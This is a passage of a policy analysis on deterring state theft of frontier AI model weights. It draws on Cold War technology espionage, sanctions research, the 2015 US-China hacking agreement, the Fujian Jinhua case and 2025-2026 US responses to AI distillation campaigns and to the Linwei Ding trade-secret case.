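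There is little sign that the Soviet Union chose to stop collecting technology. In the early 1980s, requests on the commission's list grew by about 15% a year, and collectors met about 50% more of them each year than in the late 1970s, though some of these figures may date from before the expulsions. If Weiss is right that the KGB's technology collection never recovered, it was because the KGB had lost its officers and sources rather than because the Soviet government had lost interest.

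### East German spying and productivity

The most careful measurement of such gains is for East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, combined economic statistics with the records of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. Between 1968 and 1989, the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West, each with a date, a source and keywords.

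Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 draft of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* sets out the method. They took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched as many as they could to 16 industries. "IBM", for instance, pointed to computers and electronics, by far the largest target. For each industry they also calculated total factor productivity, which is the output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain. They then tested whether the gap between West and East Germany narrowed more in industries that had recently received more stolen information:

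change in productivity gap = β × past inflow of stolen information + other factors

A negative β means spying helped East Germany catch up. The other factors include the initial gap and each side's own research, which Glitz and Meyersson measured by patent applications because they had no consistent figures for research spending.

A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have aimed more of its spying at industries that were already about to improve, or at those in trouble. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis twice, once using only informants who were already active at the start of the period and once using cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave a somewhat larger effect than the original comparison. They also looked for an effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, which East German spying should not have changed,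 and found none.

The published version estimates that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A ratio of 35%, for example, would have been about 30%. The spying helped East Germany considerably, but its productivity remained far below West Germany's.

The programme was also cheap. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, reports an estimate from an earlier draft that spying costing €11 million brought in €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. I would not rely on that ratio. €11 million is only about €42,000 for each of the 260 full-time staff in the Stasi's technology section in 1988, so it looks like one year's cost. It also seems to leave out what factories spent turning documents into products.

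Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items. Soviet evaluators similarly rated only 5% to 10% of fulfilled requests as most significant for military research. The benefit was also larger in industries already close to the West German level, probably because they had the people and equipment to use what they received.

Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research, as industries that received more stolen information tended to apply for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had already argued that the programme ultimately failed because the country put its resources into stealing technology instead of developing its own. Glitz and Meyersson agree that it harmed research but consider it a success overall.

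Both the harm and the success are hard to estimate. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, since a factory that copies a Western product has less to patent even if it employs just as many researchers. But the main comparison holds patenting constant, so by itself it may leave out productivity that East Germany lost by doing less research. Any longer-term damage would have appeared after 1989, when the data end.

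East Germany was already under a Western embargo on advanced technology, imposed on the whole communist bloc soon after the Second World War. As the embargo tightened in the 1980s, East Germany relied more on spying. The Stasi received 6,740 pieces of information in 1979 and a record 15,658 in 1988. The increase fits the suspicion that limiting chips may encourage the theft of weights, although the Stasi was also recruiting more informants and the government badly wanted its own microchips. The spying ended only when the East German state collapsed, so the state could no longer be punished for it, but German courts tried many of the informants.

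### From blueprints to weights

All three programmes mainly brought back information that engineers still had to turn into working technology. Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its copy more than four years later. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. An informant delivered the technology in September 1988, but the company still had to learn to manufacture it.

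A state can use stolen weights without building a factory, so the benefit begins much sooner than it did in any of these cases, but it also ends sooner. A bomb design from 1945 was still dangerous decades later, whereas open-weight models overtook GPT-5 in less than nine months. The two or three years that Stalin may have saved are therefore a poor guide to the value of stolen weights.

The historical shortages apply better to stolen models. The Soviet Union had a bomb design long before it had enough plutonium, and a state could likewise have a frontier model without enough chips to use it widely. But a bomb is useless without its full charge of plutonium, while a model running on 16 chips might be enough for a hacking team.

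Running a stolen model also takes much less skill than copying a radar. East Germany gained most from stolen technology in industries where it was already strong. That pattern probably applies more to stolen training methods, and to using a stolen model to build better ones, than to running a stolen model.

A state that relied on stealing models might neglect its own developers, as East Germany seems to have neglected its research. But a stolen model that can do a useful share of AI research might make up for this by speeding up the state's own progress, which copying computers apparently did not do for the Soviet Union.

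Beria's suspicions and Weiss's faulty chips suggest that developers could try to defend against theft by leaving a doctored model where an intruder would find it. A thief can test a model's abilities within hours, but ruling out hidden flaws that appear only in certain conditions is much harder. A cautious state would have to spend time checking, as Khariton's team did, while its lead shrank.

These cases offer less guidance on deterrence. The thefts continued despite prison sentences, expulsions and embargoes, but nobody seems to have told the Soviet or East German government in advance what the penalty for a theft would be. A successful threat would also have left fewer records for historians to find.

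The United States had the most to withhold from the Soviet Union in the 1970s, when the Soviets were buying American grain and wanted Western credit and technology. But the United States had no proof of the spying until 1981. By then, President Carter had already cancelled several computer sales to punish the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan.

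## Research on whether penalties change state behaviour

Economic sanctions provide better evidence on deterrence than Cold War espionage does, because governments have openly threatened and imposed them hundreds of times. Most of those disputes did not involve stolen technology, but in two the United States was responding to alleged Chinese theft of company secrets.

### How often sanctions succeed

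The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a study by the Peterson Institute, an American think tank. They examined 174 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000, and scored 204 results because some episodes had several targets or goals. They gave each result one mark from 1 to 4 for how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and another for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the marks and counted 9 or more as a success. If a country got everything it wanted, but mainly by military force, the result might score 4 × 2 = 8 and count as a failure.

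By this measure 34% of the results were successes, and the rate depended on the goal.

| Goal of the sanctions | Results | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime or move to democracy | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening an adversary's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |

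Hufbauer and colleagues describe a score of 9 as a modest contribution to a goal that the country partly achieved.

The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this was too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 cases, out of 115, that an earlier edition had counted as successes, and accepted only five, or about 4% of all cases. Pape judged that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others, that there was no evidence in eight that the target had made the concessions demanded, that six were not economic sanctions, and that three were too unclear to call. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who worked on the original study, defended it, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

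The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues give sanctions some credit when sanctions helped a wider campaign, while Pape asked what sanctions can achieve alone. Pape's question is more relevant to weight theft because the United States is unlikely to go to war with China over it.

Pape also distinguishes sanctions, which hurt a country's economy to try to change its government's mind, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken its military whether or not the government changes its mind. Cutting off the chip supply of a state that stole weights would do some of both, and a success rate for sanctions would not measure the military effect.

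Newer data show similar results. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews a database of 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023. Of the 455 cases meant to defend human rights, about 40% ended in total or partial success, about 15% failed, and about 40% were still in place. These outcomes are based on public statements by the governments that imposed the sanctions, and those governments may call a policy a success because they want to end it.

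CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the academic consensus on success rates at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions, but about 20% for most targeted ones, such as restrictions on a single sector. Putting an AI company on the Entity List or blocking its assets is a targeted measure, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

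When sanctions fail to change a state's behaviour, they have usually still hurt it. Felbermayr and colleagues find that sanctions do large and often lasting damage to the target's economy. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all scholars expected sanctions to hurt Russia badly, but almost none expected them to make it withdraw.

### Threats that nobody had to carry out

These counts consist mostly of sanctions that were imposed, which creates a selection effect that seriously limits what they show about deterrence. The governments most likely to give way do so when threatened, so they rarely enter the data. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to steal something and the threat of sanctions deters 80 of them. The other 20 go ahead, and sanctions then persuade two of those to back down. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 10%, although the policy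 worked on 82 of the 100 governments.

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) tested the idea on 195 disputes in which the United States threatened other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or the environment. American law sets a formal procedure for such threats, so researchers can find the ones that ended quietly.

| Type of dispute | Cases | Success when only threatened | Success when imposed |
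|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environment | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

The stakes in these cases were fairly low. A government that changes its rules on fishing nets isn't giving up anything it thinks it needs to survive. Drezner expects the same pattern in security disputes, though with more failures overall. But governments often keep those threats secret, and the 1990 edition of the Peterson Institute study contained only five cases that ended with a threat.

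*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers a broader set of 1,412 cases, about half of them trade disputes. The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. It is 27% if the target must give in at least partly and cases with unknown or unfinished outcomes count as failures. It is 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and the unknown and unfinished cases are left out.

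Their figures also allow a comparison like Drezner's. Counting settlements as successes, 262 of the 567 cases that involved only a threat succeeded (46%), compared with 314 of the 845 cases in which a government imposed sanctions (37%). Threats still succeed more often, but by a much smaller margin than in Drezner's data.

*Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites research on the same data in which threats of severe harm worked far better than threats of mild harm.

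Nuclear weapons may be the closest parallel to stolen weights. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions on would-be nuclear states credible. After that, sanctions failed to stop weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of them deterred other states from starting. The deterred states depended heavily on the United States for trade and protection. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so nuclear sanctions looked ineffective.

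Miller's result suggests that Washington should threaten sanctions before a theft and expect little from imposing them afterwards. But the threat may be less effective against China, because South Korea and Taiwan, which Miller studied in detail, both relied on the United States for their defence, and China doesn't. A nuclear programme also takes years and needs large buildings, so a government can be caught while it still has time to stop, but once a state has copied a model's weights, the theft is complete.

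### Threatening a large rival

Several of these findings suggest that US sanctions are less likely to work against a state like China. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded 46% of the time when the two countries had been friendly beforehand and 19% of the time when they had been hostile. Of about 47 results between hostile countries, nine were successes, and only two of those came without military force or the threat of it. Sanctions also succeeded less often against autocracies (28%) than against democracies (47%).

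Drezner's explanation is that rivals expect further disputes with each other. A state therefore worries more than an ally would that any concession will weaken it in the next dispute, and it may prefer a long deadlock that harms both sides more. If Beijing visibly gave in to a threat over model weights, it might expect to face the same threat over Taiwan.

Felbermayr and colleagues report that sanctions usually cost the country imposing them very little, partly because it is usually much larger than its target. The United States has no such size advantage over China, which can retaliate. It would do better acting with other countries. Under the strict definition of success used by Morgan and colleagues, sanctions imposed by several countries succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for those imposed by one country.

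*International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) draws on cases from Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and argues that gradual escalation and weak enforcement let sanctioned states adapt instead of complying. American chip controls, which Washington has tightened in steps since 2022 and sometimes loosened, fit that description fairly well.

One reason for more optimism is that a state told not to steal weights is being asked to give up something it doesn't yet have. That looks like one of the modest goals that succeed about half the time, and it is easier to obey quietly than a demand to withdraw an army. But a government that believes it is losing a race for decisive capability will see the demand as a request to accept dangerous inferiority, which belongs with the major goals in the table.

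### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The most hopeful example of deterrence began in February 2013, when Mandiant, an American security company, published evidence that a Chinese army unit in Shanghai, Unit 61398, had been stealing from Western companies for years. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers. According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), this was the first time the United States had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking.

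Many people in Washington doubted that the charges would achieve anything, but in April 2015 President Obama went further and signed an order allowing the Treasury to freeze foreign hackers' assets. That summer, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. On September 25, during a state visit to Washington, President Xi Jinping agreed with Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage.

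FireEye, which had by then bought Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests and found that their hacking had fallen. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) puts the drop at 90% over two years.

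MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) reports that the count had already fallen to 10 a month by the start of September 2015. On these figures, about nine-tenths of the fall came before the two presidents reached their agreement, which weakens the case for crediting the agreement.

The earlier pressure is a more plausible cause of the decline, which began in mid-2014, only weeks after the first indictments. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that FireEye's Kevin Mandia also named the threat of sanctions among the causes. But FireEye's monthly figures cover active intrusions, so a break-in that lasted several months presumably appears several times. If so, new break-ins may have started falling before the charges. Some companies may also have removed intruders after reading Mandiant's report.

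The main rival explanation is that Xi was reforming the army for his own reasons. He had been fighting corruption since taking power in late 2012, and some of the hackers seem to have been earning money on the side. The indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought China was keeping the agreement because it wanted a modern, less corrupt army. The new military branch that took over hacking was created on the last day of 2015, too late to explain most of the decline, but the anti-corruption campaign fits the dates better.

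Some of the fall may not have been real, because FireEye could see only its own customers' networks and the hackers may have become quieter and more selective. But the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency also reported less Chinese hacking, and FireEye blamed the decline when it laid off about a tenth of its staff.

These explanations fit together quite well. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, suspected that Beijing had told its hackers to steal only things worth stealing, and to do it less obviously. American pressure then gave Xi another reason to stop thefts that embarrassed him and mainly enriched other people. The pressure succeeded, but this was an easy case because Xi already had reasons to stop. If Chertoff was right about the order, it would still have allowed hackers to steal something as valuable as a frontier model.

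The agreement's wording has the same weakness. It covered theft for commercial advantage but not ordinary spying, so a state that stole a model for its intelligence service could claim to have kept the promise.

China's restraint didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with hacking firms that manage other companies' computer systems. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, partly over technology theft, so China had less reason to expect good treatment in return for restraint. The tariffs can't be the whole explanation, because some of the hacking in the indictment predated them.

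Even a temporary pause in theft would matter more for AI models than for most secrets. A two-year pause would outlast three consecutive seven-month leads.

### Fujian Jinhua and Micron

In the second case the United States did impose a penalty, and it was devastating. Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company founded in 2016, was building a factory for DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominated that market. Jinhua hired the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to help develop its technology. American prosecutors alleged that engineers who left Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC took Micron designs meant for Jinhua. The prosecutors valued the trade secrets at up to $8.75 billion.

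The Commerce Department announced at the end of October 2018 that it was putting Jinhua on the Entity List, and the Justice Department unsealed its charges three days later. UMC suspended its work for Jinhua almost at once, and American suppliers of chipmaking equipment withdrew their engineers, so Jinhua could not bring its nearly finished factory into full production.

The courts took much longer. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Micron and Jinhua settled their lawsuits in December 2023. Two months later, a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case. By then, the company had been on the Entity List for more than five years.

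As with Megaspeed, Commerce didn't need to prove wrongdoing. Its stated reason for listing Jinhua was that the company's production threatened the survival of American companies that supply memory for military systems. Not needing proof of wrongdoing makes the Entity List much faster than the courts, but the list won't deter a company that expects to be added merely for competing well.

The listing also harmed one company and its local backers, while the rest of China's memory industry continued without them. CXMT, a DRAM maker in Hefei, started mass production in 2019. It said its technology was based on that of Qimonda, a bankrupt German chipmaker whose documents it had obtained legally. Nikkei reported in June 2019 that CXMT had redesigned its chips to use less American technology and avoid Jinhua's fate. By 2025 it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker.

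CXMT's caution is some of the best evidence that an Entity List entry can influence companies other than the one listed. It is less clear that the listing discouraged theft. South Korean prosecutors have since accused former Samsung employees of passing Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. Some of the alleged leaks date from 2016, two years before the listing, so they can't show whether it deterred theft.

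A memory factory was unusually vulnerable to this penalty. Jinhua had the alleged secrets but couldn't sell a chip until it had installed and tuned foreign machines, which takes many months. A ban on new supplies wouldn't switch off servers already running a stolen model, so the Jinhua case is a better guide to how a ban would affect an AI company that needed thousands of new chips every year.

### Whether punishment could arrive in time

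The United States can punish a theft only after someone notices it. In the intrusions that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2024, the median time before detection was 11 days. That figure includes many criminals who revealed themselves by demanding a ransom, whereas spies try to stay hidden. In September 2025 Google described a campaign, which it linked to China, in which hackers had stayed in American companies' networks for an average of 393 days. In 2024 American agencies said that another Chinese group had kept its access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

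The next delay comes between discovery and punishment. The table gives approximate times for four cases in which American authorities eventually acted.

| Case and country blamed | From first intrusion or copying to discovery | From discovery to first US penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 (North Korea) | 2 months | 6 weeks |
| Equifax credit records, 2017 (China) | 2 to 3 months | 30 months |
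| Micron's memory designs, 2016 (China) | Under a year | 20 months |
| SolarWinds software, 2019–2020 (Russia) | 15 months | 4 months |

Only the response to the Sony attack came within seven months of the first intrusion. Those hackers wiped the company's computers and published its emails, which made the intrusion obvious. A thief who wanted to use a stolen model would not reveal the intrusion this way.

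Security companies often name the culprit first, because they can publish without revealing a government's secrets. Mandiant traced Unit 61398 partly because its hackers had carelessly used the army's hacking network to log in to their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts. Governments tend to follow, sometimes with allies. In March 2021 Microsoft blamed a Chinese state group for breaking into its Exchange email software. The United States and its allies formally agreed in July, but the United States imposed no sanctions on China for it.

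Mandiant's report on Unit 61398 came 15 months before the indictments and 31 months before Xi's promise. Much of the theft had taken place years before the report. If the unit had stolen a model with a seven-month lead over open-weight models on the day of the report, open-weight models would have overtaken it eight months before the first charge.

How much this matters depends on the kind of penalty. In the earlier example, a seven-month lead shrinks steadily to nothing, so the share of its value still to come after t months is ((7 − t)/7)². If the developer noticed the theft at once and the government then moved as fast as it did over Sony, about two-thirds of the value would remain. At the pace of the SolarWinds response, about 18% would. If the theft also went undiscovered for 15 months, as the SolarWinds hackers did, none would remain, and cutting off chips could no longer limit what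 the thief did with the model.

Late punishment could still slow the thief's next models, so it may deter a government that doesn't expect the AI race to end before the punishment takes effect. It is close to useless against a government that needs the stolen model only long enough to find a weakness in somebody's encryption.

Washington could shorten the second delay by deciding before a theft which licences it would suspend and which companies it would list. It would still need to identify the state responsible, and a state that kept the weights on its own machines and told nobody might leave very little evidence.

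## Sanctions and blacklisting in AI cases, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the United States had several chances to punish those it believed had taken American AI technology. The accused were Chinese companies that had allegedly copied American models' answers, and a Google engineer who took documents about the company's computing systems. None of these cases involved a proven theft of weights by a state, but for a government considering one, they are the most recent evidence of how likely Washington is to act and how harshly.

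### Zhipu after two years on the Entity List

The Commerce Department put Zhipu AI, now usually called Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025. According to Just Security, the stated reason was that its AI work helped modernise China's military, not theft. The case is still relevant because listing is the first penalty that most people propose for companies that distil American models, and Z.ai has been listed for almost two years.

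Z.ai has kept releasing models. On November 23, 2026, it launched GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. The larger GLM-5.5 is late, but the reported causes don't include the listing. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put both Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, although DeepSeek was not on the list.

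Any harm from the listing was too small to stand out in a comparison of two companies, though Z.ai might have done even better without it. The listing added little to what Z.ai would have suffered anyway, because export controls already kept the best American chips from every Chinese developer, and a listed company could still rent them abroad.

A listing would probably hurt Moonshot more today than it hurt Z.ai, because Moonshot could lose a supply of Nvidia's H200 chips that Z.ai never had. Just Security points out that a listing with a presumption of refusal would override the case-by-case licences for those chips.

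### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported large-scale attempts to copy their models' abilities. Anthropic's report, the most detailed, named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the companies behind 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

The three companies wanted different things, according to Just Security. MiniMax ran the largest campaign, with more than 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot concentrated on reasoning and tool use by AI agents. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, to train its own model to produce answers that scored well. Commercial brokers supplied the accounts. One broker's network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation with unrelated requests to make it harder to spot. MiniMax redirected its campaign to a new Anthropic model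 within 24 hours of the model's release, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically, and had disguised their requests by sending them through third parties. The developers compete with the companies they accused, but the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later supported them in a September warning, reported by Townsend.

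It is much less clear how much the campaigns helped. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the benefit. IAPS adds that another model's answers sometimes fail to improve the student model, and may contribute little to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The sixteen million exchanges measure effort, and a company that expected no punishment might make that effort for a modest gain.

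The companies had good reason to expect no penalty. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. In January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Yet by mid-October 2026, Washington had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). None appears to have been added for that reason by early December.

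So far, the visible setbacks to distillation have come from the developers' own defences. Zhou describes two that Anthropic introduced in October. One stops customers from editing the record of a conversation, a technique that can expose a model's reasoning, and the other separates older models from newer ones more strictly. A source told The Business Times that safeguards of this kind had delayed GLM-5.5.

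The defences have not ended the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that the ways of using American models' answers were becoming more sophisticated (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

### The listings that Washington withheld

In 2025 a committee of officials from several departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Reuters broke the story on June 17, 2026, and Stan (2026) relays it in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, connects the delay to an upcoming meeting between President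 Trump and President Xi.

The committee had approved the listings because it regarded the companies as risks to national security, not as a punishment for distillation. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services. The episode is still relevant to theft, because the same committee would probably have to approve a listing in response to stolen weights. The officials had examined the evidence and decided that it was good enough, but Washington let the matter drop because acting would have harmed the United States. That decision is the last move in the three-move game described earlier.

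A more favourable reading is that the administration was keeping the listings in reserve as leverage. That could work if DeepSeek knew what it had to do to stay off the list, but the administration has set no public condition. DeepSeek's managers could reasonably conclude that a listing depends on how well the two presidents are getting on, and that they would gain nothing by behaving better.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the clearest threat of sanctions on July 21, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. He said the administration would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for stolen American technology. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," he told Fox Business, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He gave no deadline and didn't say what a company could do to avoid sanctions.

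DeepSeek eventually faced a new restriction, but for another reason. In late July the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, but it didn't make the order public until October 19. The department was worried about servers in China and the Chinese authorities' possible access to sensitive American data, according to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*. DeepSeek probably lost little revenue, since it gives most of its models away.

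### Linwei Ding and the October sanctions

On the day that order became public, the US government also punished five Chinese companies and funds over an actual theft of AI secrets by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network (2026). While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said Ding told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the documents to a personal computer.

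The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026).

The difference between the two charges matters for deterring a state because only the espionage charge requires a link to a foreign government. Prosecutors had a good deal of evidence about Ding's plans, including his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government and his written wish to help China reach an internationally competitive level of computing power. Unless the appeal succeeds, even this evidence will not have produced a lasting espionage conviction. A state that worked through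 a private company could expect American prosecutors to have at least as much trouble.

The State Department can impose sanctions without a jury verdict. On October 19 it sanctioned Zhisuan under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act after finding that the company had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator that had given Zhisuan its first funding in return for a stake, and three investment entities linked to the incubator. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists all five.

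OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, lists five sanctions on MiraclePlus's funds in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). Five is the minimum under the act. The Treasury froze the funds' property under American jurisdiction and banned nearly all dealings with them. It also restricted American loans to the funds, American investment in them, and their foreign exchange dealings and bank transfers. OFAC's entries for the funds block their property, although China Money Network describes the list they are on as "non-blocking". Americans have until January 19, 2027 to wind up existing dealings with the funds, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

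The sanctions are a serious penalty for a venture investor like MiraclePlus, which may find it hard to raise or move dollars. Other investors now have a reason to ask founders where their technology came from. If a state wanted its AI companies to use stolen weights, the companies' backers might be more nervous than before. But MiraclePlus and Zhisuan are small compared with China's AI industry, and the sanctions did not cover any government body.

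The sanctions also came late, almost three years after Ding's last download and more than four years after the copying began. The act had been in force for three years before the United States first used it, only eight months before these sanctions, against Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, and two companies for dealing in trade secrets stolen from an American company. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes one of the companies, Matrix, which trades under the name Operation Zero.

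That delay is a reason for caution about relying on laws that require sanctions. The president can waive the sanctions, and also has some discretion earlier, in deciding whom to name as a thief. An administration that wants to avoid a dispute can delay naming anyone.

### Two proposals for a stronger response

Just Security and IAPS both think distillation continues because it carries almost no risk. IAPS argues that the Chinese companies presumably knew they were breaking the developers' terms of service and carried on because they expected to lose very little compared with the value of what they took. In the break-even formula, q was close to zero.

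Just Security proposes raising the penalty in three phases. In the first, Commerce would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse licences. Bot Mutiny reports the same terms for Megaspeed's listing in November. The legal standard is low, since officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens American security or foreign policy. The proposal would exempt talks about AI safety so that the listing doesn't end useful contact between researchers.

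If the companies carried on, the president would declare a national emergency over the theft of frontier AI and issue an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The order would stop American cloud companies from giving the listed developers computing power for training. It would also allow the Treasury to freeze the assets of the executives, engineers and account brokers involved. This phase would also restrict American investment in the developers and label them Chinese military companies, which makes it harder for them to sell to the US government.

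The Treasury would freeze the companies' own assets only in the last phase. It could then also threaten foreign cloud companies and chip smugglers that kept serving them. At each stage, Washington would say what the developers had to do to get the measures lifted, such as dismantling their networks of fraudulent accounts.

IAPS also favours the Entity List, but gives more weight to the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. IAPS argues that the act covers anyone who gives significant support to a theft, including the account brokers. Its third recommendation is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop minimum standards to help smaller AI providers detect and block distillation.

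The two proposals differ most over whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. A developer sells those answers to anyone who pays, so the claim that millions of them together amount to a secret is new. IAPS thinks the claim may hold up, while Just Security prefers to start with laws that don't depend on it. Developers guard their weights closely and don't sell them, so this problem would largely disappear if weights were stolen. The legal case for sanctions would then be much stronger than it is for distillation.

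The phased approach suits weight theft less well. Distillation is a continuing activity, so Washington can raise the pressure until it stops, but a theft is already complete once the thief has the weights. Several rounds of warnings could easily outlast the stolen model's lead. For weights, the harsher measures would have to come first, and the thief would have to know about them before the theft.

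DeepSeek would also lose less from the threatened second phase now than it would have in the spring, because Washington's November limits on rented chips already do much of what Just Security proposed holding back for that phase.

### Subsidiaries, rare earths and American customers

A blacklisted company can set up a new subsidiary that isn't on the list. Kharon, a risk intelligence firm that Just Security cites, found that blacklisted Chinese technology companies had done so within weeks.

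Commerce issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to stop this. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Commerce suspended it less than two months later as part of the trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as giving the truce more time.

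The rule was still not in force in early December, so Commerce had to name Megaspeed's related companies one by one. Blocking sanctions don't have this weakness, because the Treasury already applies its own 50% rule. That is a reason to use blocking sanctions against a company that received stolen weights, although they would provoke Beijing more.

China's best means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. Just Security cites research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate the heavier ones and only small reserves of them. China has restricted exports of critical minerals before. American AI developers do little business in China, so Beijing can't easily hurt them directly. If the United States punished China for a theft from OpenAI, the retaliation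 might therefore hurt American manufacturers that need magnets, and they would have a strong reason to lobby against the punishment.

China has used its formal sanctions list more cautiously. It added 39 parties in 2025, down from 113 in 2024, according to WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026). Most of the listed companies are defence contractors with no civilian sales in China, so they lose little. After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, China suspended its measures against five of the parties.

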